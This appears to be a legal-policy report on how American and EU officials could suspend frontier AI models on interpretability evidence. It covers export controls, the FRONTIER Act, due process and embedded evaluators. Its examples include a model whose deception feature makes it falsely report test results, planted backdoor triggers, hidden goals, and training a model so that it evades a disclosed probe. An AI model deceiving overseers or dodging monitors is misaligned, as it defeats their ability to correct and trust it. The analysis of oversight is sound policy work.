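On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after his department assessed the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could still use Mythos 5.

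Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often, too. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This assessment is awkward for the department because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

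A short suspension is easier to justify if people use the time to gather evidence, as they did here. But none of the tests required Fable 5 to be offline, so the government could have asked for them while the model stayed in use. Once officials knew which requests got past the safeguards, a developer could block those requests and measure the result. Finding a hidden goal would not give a developer such a list, so it might take months to show that the goal had been removed.

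In the same post, Anthropic also committed to giving government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that the partners can test both the models and their safeguards. It will share information about serious jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments expressly gives officials a model's activations or the developer's interpretability results.

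By October Trump had also announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary pact with developers that relies largely on companies policing themselves, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The June suspension gives companies reason to doubt how voluntary such arrangements are. The Atlantic Council warned that firms may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement. An engineer who found a deception feature before release and reported it under the pact would be supplying the evidence for a halt.

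### Whether access to a model is an export

A company exports a technology when it sends the technology abroad. Under the department's regulations, a company also exports a technology when it *releases* it to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. Lutnick's letter relied on both rules. But Fable 5's users send and receive text, and never see the model's weights or source code.

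According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treating this exchange as a release stretches the term considerably. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

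The department's best reply is that access to a model is a kind of release if enough of its answers give the technology away through *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on those answers. Anthropic has complained about foreign laboratories doing this. The rule on object code weakens the argument, though, because reconstructing source code from object code is a similarly slow and imperfect way to extract a technology.

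Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control. The weights fit the regulations best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign staff. Particular answers might also count as technology if they contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks, but the letter named the two models, not a category of answers. The broadest target is access to the running model. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

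The two provisions Lutnick cited raise further doubts. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter applied to nationals of every country and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits an advanced AI model better, but the department still has to show that there is an export to control.

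Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. At least one company sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

### An export letter based on an internal finding

The legal argument over the June letter was almost entirely about the word "export", with little about proof. Export control might therefore appeal to an official who has a finding about a model's internals. Lutnick gave no reasons and Kessler needed no other agency's agreement, so in practice a probe result could have supported the letter as easily as a jailbreak did.

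The limit on subject matter is more restrictive. The example model gives false reports about software tests, which have no obvious connection with military intelligence, so a letter about them would be hard to defend. If researchers instead found that a model that refuses to write exploits still represents working exploits internally, and that steering made it write them, the department could argue that a foreign intelligence service might obtain the same result.

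Such a letter would also obstruct the people best placed to check the finding. The developer's foreign employees could not access the model without a licence, and some of them might be the researchers who trained the probe. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, would also need a licence. A halt meant to give a second team time to repeat the steering test could exclude that team.

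### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 and developed from the draft they published in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same scale of harm and much the same three causes.

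The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based only on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis and would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. A developer that violated an order would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

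At the hearing, the Secretary would have the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor. There it means information that supports a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission has occurred. If judges borrowed that meaning, the standard would be close to "reason to suspect", the easiest to meet of the six legal standards described earlier. The Secretary would then need only modest certainty that a very large danger existed.

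Several other provisions would suit internal evidence:

- The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, so a developer could examine the probe's training data and threshold instead of hearing about them orally.
- If the department has published test methods that bear on the finding, it must apply them before making the finding. It could publish a protocol for deception probes that includes a control with random directions.
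- An order may cover only some uses, such as agentic sessions.
- An order may cover a model that the developer runs only in its own laboratory, which a restriction or recall under the EU AI Act would not affect.
- Unless the order provides otherwise, it extends to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or "internal representations".

The largest developers would also have to hire an evaluator that the department licenses. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This test is close to the cost formula, although the test for an emergency order does not mention benefits. Evaluators would be entitled to the records, staff and "systems" that they reasonably need, which could include activations. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would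 have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill is much weaker when a risk is serious but not imminent. The evaluator could recommend corrective action, and the developer would have to reply in writing with what it planned to do. It could be fined for not replying, but apparently not for replying that it would do very little. The department could order a new assessment to reproduce the evaluator's findings, which might at least settle whether a disputed feature was real.

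ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel matters here because usually only a developer's employees know what its interpretability team has found.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents sensible policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The table compares the draft with the June letter and the FRONTIER Act.

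| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Test | None published | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Harm that counts | Not stated | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over 1 billion dollars in damage | The same |
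| Causes that count | Not stated | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading developer or user | Biological weapon; cyberattack; evading the developer's controls |
| Who has to justify the halt | Nobody, when Commerce sent it | The Secretary, at a hearing | Commerce, in court |
| Evaluators | None | Licensed by Commerce | Registered with Commerce |

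Both bills place the burden of proof on the government. They differ mainly in whether the government can stop the model before proving its case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model and then defend the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to persuade a judge, presumably on the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not".

The invented figures from the cost calculation illustrate what this difference might be worth. Suppose a dangerous model would cause 100 billion dollars of harm, equally likely on any day over two years, and a court needs 30 days to decide. Leaving a dangerous model running for those 30 days would cause an expected 4.1 billion dollars of harm, while stopping a safe one would cost about 0.1 billion. Stopping the model before the court decides is cheaper whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 2.4%.

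That argument depends on officials acting in good faith, and events in June gave some reason to doubt that they do. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A judge would have asked why Commerce had singled out Fable 5 when other models could do the same things. In its June Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested a compromise in which the agency could impose a temporary remedy in imminent cases, but the remedy would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

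The framework was also more open to other kinds of evidence. One of its options would let an agency impose fines or ban further releases when an assessment found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, even if the risk was not imminent. A finding of a hidden goal could meet that test, but only if an evaluator accepted the finding, because another option would bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk.

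Critics objected most to how the draft treats evaluators and the power to block models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would rule out another letter like the one in June. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

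Interpretability would probably be one of the first things evaluators dropped in that competition. It is expensive and needs deep access, and a developer has little reason to hire an evaluator who might find an alarming feature that nobody can explain. A licensing authority could require evaluators to look inside models, but the FRONTIER Act does not specifically tell the department to do so.

The duty to report within 72 hours also differs slightly between the bills. The period starts when the evaluator completes its assessment under Anthropic's draft, and when the evaluator concludes that the risk is imminent under the FRONTIER Act. A probe result that alarmed an evaluator in the first week of a three-month assessment could go unreported much longer under Anthropic's draft.

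Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough". The revision does not appear to change the test for blocking a model. The company also objected to a stronger federal power, an ongoing authority for the Commerce Department to seek injunctions, and this was one of the disagreements that stalled a bipartisan Senate bill, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

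The FRONTIER Act might not prevent another letter like the June one either. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but the department could say that an export letter rests on military intelligence instead. If the letter gave no reasons, the developer would have to prove what the real reason was.

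### Whether a hidden defect can be imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which describes the timing of the risk, not of the harm. In ordinary speech, a danger is imminent when the harm is about to happen, which few findings from inside a model can show.

Suppose evaluators confirm that a model has a hidden goal and estimate a 2% chance that it will cause mass casualties over the next year, with the risk spread evenly. The chance of this happening during a 45-day provisional order is only about 0.25%, so the casualties could hardly be called imminent. But the risk exists today, so on a literal reading the Secretary could act.

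The developer would answer that every risk posed by a model in use is "present", so this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and that Congress would not create an emergency power for slow dangers. The Secretary could reply that "imminent" still excludes risks that do not exist yet, such as those of a model that would become dangerous only if a power company connected it to the grid next year. The literal reading fits the definition better, but a department that relied on it alone would run a considerable risk of losing in court.

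The table applies both meanings to five findings. Except for the example model, it assumes researchers have confirmed the finding and the possible harm is catastrophic.

| Internal finding | Harm about to happen | "Present or impending" risk |
|---|---|---|
| The example model's deception feature | No | No, because nothing links it to a catastrophe |
| A planted trigger that will activate on a known date next month | Yes | Yes |
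| A planted trigger that responds to a secret phrase | Only if somebody hostile is about to use the phrase | Probably |
| A concealed ability to help make a pathogen | Only if somebody is close to using it | Probably, if users could bring it out |
| A hidden goal with unknown content | No | Doubtful |

Harm from a latent defect can therefore be imminent in the ordinary sense, but only when researchers know what will trigger it and have reason to expect it soon. The Atlantic Council's proposed standard would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government could suspend a widely used model. A defect that has not yet hurt anyone causes no ongoing harm, so the standard would rule out suspension even for the planted trigger with a known date. It would have been a sensible check on the June letter, but it would prevent the government from acting until the first sabotage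 had occurred.

The hidden goal with unknown content would cause trouble for the Secretary even on the literal reading. An order under the FRONTIER Act must describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances from which the risk arises and state the conditions for lifting it. If the condition were that the probe stops firing, the developer could train the model until it did, and the goal might survive in a form the probe no longer detects. The Secretary could instead require a second team to search with methods the developer has not seen. If that team found nothing, the Secretary would have to lift the order, even though a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the goal is gone.

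## Due process and review by the courts

A regulator with the legal power to halt a model can still lose in court if the developer had no fair chance to answer the evidence. American and European courts both require this chance, though they let officials postpone it in an emergency. The chance to answer matters more than usual for interpretability evidence, because the developer has the weights and is often the only party able to find a mistake quickly.

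### The Mathews factors

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take a person's or company's property without "due process of law". The Supreme Court set out the usual test for how much process that requires in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

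- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a wrong decision, and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of further safeguards.

Eldridge lost, largely because the Court thought the risk of error was low. Most disability decisions depended on "routine, standard, and unbiased medical reports by physician specialists", and he could read the file and reply in writing.

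A judge could not say the same of a deception probe, because the method has no agreed protocol and one team produced all the evidence about the example model. When other researchers rebuilt the Apollo probe, they also measured a much lower detection rate than the published one.

Further safeguards could also change many decisions. With the weaker of the two invented tests described earlier, a flagged model had a 3.7% chance of being dangerous, enough for a halt at the 2% threshold. Suppose officials then run a second test with the same error rates but a different method, so that its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If the second test also flags the model, the probability rises to 12.5%. If it clears the model, the probability falls back to 1%, and a halt is no longer justified. The second test would clear about 77% of the flagged models. Real tests would share some of their mistakes,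 so the benefit would be smaller, but still far greater than any benefit a hearing could have given Eldridge.

The developer would benefit from receiving the probe's training examples and threshold, and from ten days in which its engineers could steer the model with random directions and compare flagged sessions with the logs. An oral hearing about the word "deception" would help it very little. At the invented figure of 1 billion dollars for the harm from false reports, spread over two years, a ten-day delay exposes users to about 14 million dollars of harm if the model is dangerous, while a ten-day suspension costs about 33 million dollars if it is safe. The *Mathews* factors therefore favour notice before any order against the example model.

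### Emergencies

When delay is dangerous, a regulator can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), mine operators challenged a federal law that told inspectors to stop a mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger. The Supreme Court upheld the law. An operator could ask for temporary relief as soon as the order arrived, officials had to answer within five days, and the courts could review the result. The Court also thought the law's criteria were specific enough to limit mistakes by inspectors.

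A planted trigger that will start sabotaging code next week fits *Hodel* well. The FRONTIER Act would allow 30 days for a decision after the developer asks for a hearing, which is much longer than the five days in *Hodel* but probably not too long. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days between suspending a bank's president and deciding whether to continue the suspension. A grand jury had already indicted him, and the Court reasoned that this independent finding made an arbitrary suspension less likely.

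Officials with an interpretability finding could copy that safeguard. If a second team confirmed the steering result before officials issued the order, judges would probably tolerate a longer wait for the hearing. Without that confirmation, the order would rest only on the claim the developer disputes.

### Evidence the developer may see

A party keeps its right to answer the evidence against it even in a national security case. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, stopped the work, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision.

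In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the statutory bar on judicial review did not cover a claim that the procedure was unfair. The government had to tell Ralls about the planned action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls had no right to see classified material.

Academic researchers' probe results would normally be unclassified, so the example model's developer could demand them, but results from the National Security Agency's tests might stay secret. A developer that learns only that a classified test found a dangerous feature cannot check for mistakes such as a badly set threshold.

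If the government discloses its probe, the developer can train the model to evade it, a problem that did not arise in Ralls's case. Officials could show the full method only to the developer's outside experts, under a confidentiality order, and withhold a second method for checking any repair. The government could not use the withheld method to justify the original order, because the developer would have had no chance to respond to it.

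### Export controls and the Legion suit

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge set aside an ordinary federal order that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most Commerce Department decisions from that kind of review. A judge therefore could not strike down an export letter like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June merely because the evidence was weak.

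A company can still argue that the department plainly exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. The first argument rarely succeeds, but it is stronger here than in most cases because it is unclear whether access to a model is an "export". Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), American judges interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

The due-process claim depends on what the company has lost. The government would cite a 1904 case about tea imports, *Buttfield v. Stranahan*, in which the Supreme Court said nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could have replied that the letter stopped its business with Americans too, because the company could not check users' nationality. But it complied and negotiated, and a customer sued instead.

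Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, filed its suit on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). In the complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate statute on economic sanctions protects from control.

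The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful. The government could argue that the case is moot. Legion could reasonably respond by citing *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after officials had taken him off the No Fly List, because they had failed to show that they would not put him back on it. Nothing in the June settlement stops Commerce from sending another letter.

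Legion's position as a customer is weaker. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the action was against the home and harmed them only indirectly. On that reasoning, none of the example model's 100 million users could demand a hearing, and the developer would have to speak for them.

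### The Pentagon's supply-chain cases

Two federal courts have reached opposite results on how the government may act against an AI company. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic kept contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

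A 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its function. The Pentagon must normally give notice before it excludes a supplier, but may delay the notice for an urgent security reason. Anthropic learned of the exclusion on 4 March, received the supporting material on 19 March, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

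The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process. The majority found ample evidence of risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority considered Anthropic's good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as limited to subversive and deceptive acts.

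A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had set aside the designation under the other, narrower statute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic before acting and had shown no urgency that excused its failure to do so. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, part of which it had since abandoned. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

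If every model is opaque, opacity is no reason to act against only one of them. An interpretability finding about one model could provide a reason to treat it differently. But officials would have to examine rival models too. Otherwise, the developer could argue that they found the feature in its model only because they had looked nowhere else.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, officials acting on a similar statute would not have to prove that a developer meant any harm, but they would still have to connect the risk to something a person might do to the product. A planted trigger easily meets that condition. The example model's deception feature fits it less easily, because the feature emerged in training and nobody appears to have wanted it.

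The ruling is a weaker precedent for a public halt than it looks, because the Pentagon was choosing what to buy, and the exclusion left everyone outside its supply chain free to use Claude. When the same court refused in April to pause the exclusion, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A judge reviewing the suspension of a model with 100 million users would find much more in the developer's favor and, in most cases, no war to weigh against it.

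On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It complained in its petition that an American company "receives less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the court agrees to rehear the case, it would ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment, and the ruling on notice after the fact might not survive.

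### When the government must ask a judge first

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the Commerce Department could not stop a model until it had persuaded a judge. To stop the model while the case continued, the department would need a *preliminary injunction*, a temporary court order. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the party seeking one must show that it is likely to win, that it would likely suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest.

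Government agencies seeking an injunction must meet the same test as other parties unless Congress sets a lower one. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the National Labor Relations Board wanted an injunction to make the company rehire workers it had dismissed during a union campaign. The lower courts had asked, in part, whether the Board had "reasonable cause" to believe that the law had been broken, but the Supreme Court held that the Board had to meet the ordinary test. An authority with only a reason to suspect the example model would therefore not get an injunction.

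The requirement of likely harm is the hardest to meet with evidence about a model's internals. In *Winter*, a case about the effects of Navy sonar on whales, the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. If a model had a 2% chance of causing mass casualties, the cost formula would favour stopping it, but a judge who followed *Winter* literally would refuse because the harm is possible rather than likely. Congress could avoid this by requiring proof of the risk itself, as in the Benzene case.

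Asking a judge first need not be slow, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if the danger is immediate, even without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Engineers who had confirmed a trigger and knew the date it would activate could probably get such an order the same day.

The same four conditions apply when a developer asks a judge to suspend a halt. Lost revenue usually does not count as irreparable harm, because a court can award money later. A developer would answer that it can seldom recover such losses from the federal government, and some courts accept that argument.

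### The right to be heard in the European Union

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model developers the procedural rights that companies already have under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. They must also give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand. In an urgent case they may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

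The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a right to see the file, subject to legitimate confidentiality, and a right to an effective remedy before a court. Before fining a developer, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. In ten working days, the example model's developer could repeat the steering test with random directions, but might not have time to check a large sample of logs by hand.

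A developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. However, Article 93 lets the Commission only *request* a restriction or recall. Because EU courts annul only acts that have binding legal effects, the Commission might argue that they cannot annul a request. The developer would respond that refusing a request can bring a large fine. That argument should succeed, since few companies would regard such a request as optional.

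Bayer waited almost five years for the General Court's judgment on its insecticides. A developer that replaces its models every eight months would gain nothing useful from winning that late, so in practice the dispute would be about *interim relief*, an order that suspends the measure while the case continues. The developer must show that its case is plausible, that it urgently needs the order to prevent serious and irreparable damage, and that the balance of interests is in its favour. Judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. Pfizer asked for a suspension when the EU banned its antibiotic virginiamycin. The court's president refused in 1999 because public health took priority over the company's losses, and the ban was in force for three years before the main judgment.

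### How closely EU judges check the evidence

EU judges review the Commission's complex scientific and economic assessments for *manifest error*, a mistake serious enough to make the assessment implausible, rather than redoing them. Merger cases show that this review can still be demanding.

Tetra Laval, which makes carton packaging, wanted to buy Sidel, a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The European Commission blocked the deal in 2001 because it predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to dominate the other market. The EU courts annulled the decision, and in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) the Court of Justice held that courts must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant information, and whether it can support the conclusion. The quality of the evidence mattered particularly in that case because the chains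 of cause and effect were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish".

The causal chain from an activation pattern to public harm is at least as hard to discern. The table applies the *Tetra Laval* checks to a Commission request that the example model's developer restrict agentic sessions.

| Check | The example model's file |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Probably: officials can confirm the 3% and 11% figures by rerunning the tests |
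| Reliable | Doubtful until a second team repeats the work |
| Consistent | Unknown until somebody compares the probe with the session logs |
| Complete | No: the control with random directions is missing |
| Able to support the conclusion | Only for a narrow measure aimed at false reports |

A restriction based on the current file would probably fail in court. The Commission could close most of the gaps during an evaluation, so due process and court review would mainly block restrictions imposed before that work is done.

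In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must show only that harm to competition is more likely than not. The Commission had stopped the owner of the British mobile network Three from buying its rival O2. The General Court annulled that decision, partly because it required a "strong probability" of harm, and the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment.

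The Court's reasoning does not carry over neatly to AI. In a merger case, the Commission must approve or prohibit the deal, and the law favours neither outcome, so the same standard applies to both. Nobody has to approve a general-purpose model, and the AI Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission requests mitigation. A court would probably ask whether the evidence substantiates the concern, without requiring that harm be more likely than not. For a recall, where the wording is only "necessary and appropriate", the developer could reasonably argue for the merger standard.

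### Three ways to order the procedure

A legislature can let the authority act first and defend itself later, make it obtain a court order first, or keep a model off the market until the developer proves that it is safe. The table compares how each option would affect the example model, assuming that the laws and bills cited apply to it, although most cover only much larger harms.

| Design | Where it appears | If the probe merely detects the topic of deception | If the probe tracks real false reports |
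|---|---|---|---|
| Authority acts first | FRONTIER Act, June export letter | Agentic sessions stop for weeks without good reason | Users are protected at once |
| Court order first | Anthropic's draft, New York's RAISE bill as passed in 2025 | Sessions continue, and the developer pays only its lawyers | False reports continue until officials can prove the link |
| Developer proves safety | EU pesticide approval | The model stays off the market, perhaps for good | The model stays off the market |

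Whether the authority should act before a court rules depends mostly on the size of the harm. In the earlier calculation, if the potential harm is 100 billion dollars and a judge needs 30 days to decide, acting first is better whenever the probability of danger is above about 2.4%. If the potential harm is 1 billion dollars from false reports, the threshold rises to about 71%. A law that covers both kinds of case could reserve immediate orders for catastrophic risks and send everything else to a judge.

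Requiring a court order before a halt can leave a model in use even if the probe is right. The evidence that would convince a judge is a comparison of flagged sessions with their logs, which are on the developer's servers. Officials cannot make that comparison unless they can demand the logs before they sue.

Making the developer prove safety avoids that problem, since the developer already has the evidence. Requiring developers to disprove hidden goals would keep every capable model off the market, but requiring them to prove facts about a model's conduct is workable. The example model's developer could check a random sample of agentic sessions against their logs and show that the rate of false reports stays below a limit set in advance. The present rate is 0.4%, so whether the model passed would depend on the limit the legislature had set.

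## Whether officials and courts could understand and test the evidence

Whichever procedure a legislature chooses, someone outside the company has to learn that an internal finding exists and then check whether it is sound. Officials have fairly strong powers to ask questions, especially in the EU, but whether they know what to ask is mostly luck. If a case reaches an American court, a judge must also decide whether an expert may testify about the finding.

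### How a finding reaches an authority

The developer usually knows first because it has access to the model's activations. But its reporting duties mostly cover incidents and summaries of risk assessments, and finding a deception feature in a model that has not misbehaved is not an incident. If the company does not disclose the feature, officials can learn of it only from the engineer who found it or from an outsider to whom the company has given access.

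California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the statute or that its activities pose a catastrophic risk to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A member of an interpretability team would probably be covered, but a probe that fires on 3% of sessions might not give them reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic risk.

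The EU's whistleblower directive has covered the AI Act since August 2026 and protects contractors as well as employees. It applies to reports of breaches, and a worrying feature does not itself breach the Act, so the engineer would have to report that the developer had ignored the finding.

Since autumn 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so evaluators will see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The six METR employees use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants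 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table lists their terms, most of which come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

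| Evaluator | Host | Task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, with access like an employee's | Its own reports, after any redactions that Anthropic requires |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Assess whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
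| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests | Results on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Of the four teams, only Goodfire's is specifically tasked with looking inside models. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars. Goodfire's researchers may produce the most useful internal evidence of the four teams, but their main audience is the company that an authority would be investigating.

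Transluce will have six weeks of access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant any more. Transluce accepts no payment. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a regulator would have to ask for them. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

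The first reports from inside Anthropic suggest what officials can expect. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could describe what was missing and say whether their conclusions depended on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

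An evaluator can therefore disagree with its host in public, and officials who read its report would know which documents to demand. They could not base a halt on the report alone, because neither they nor a judge could check evidence the company had blacked out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organization obtained a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

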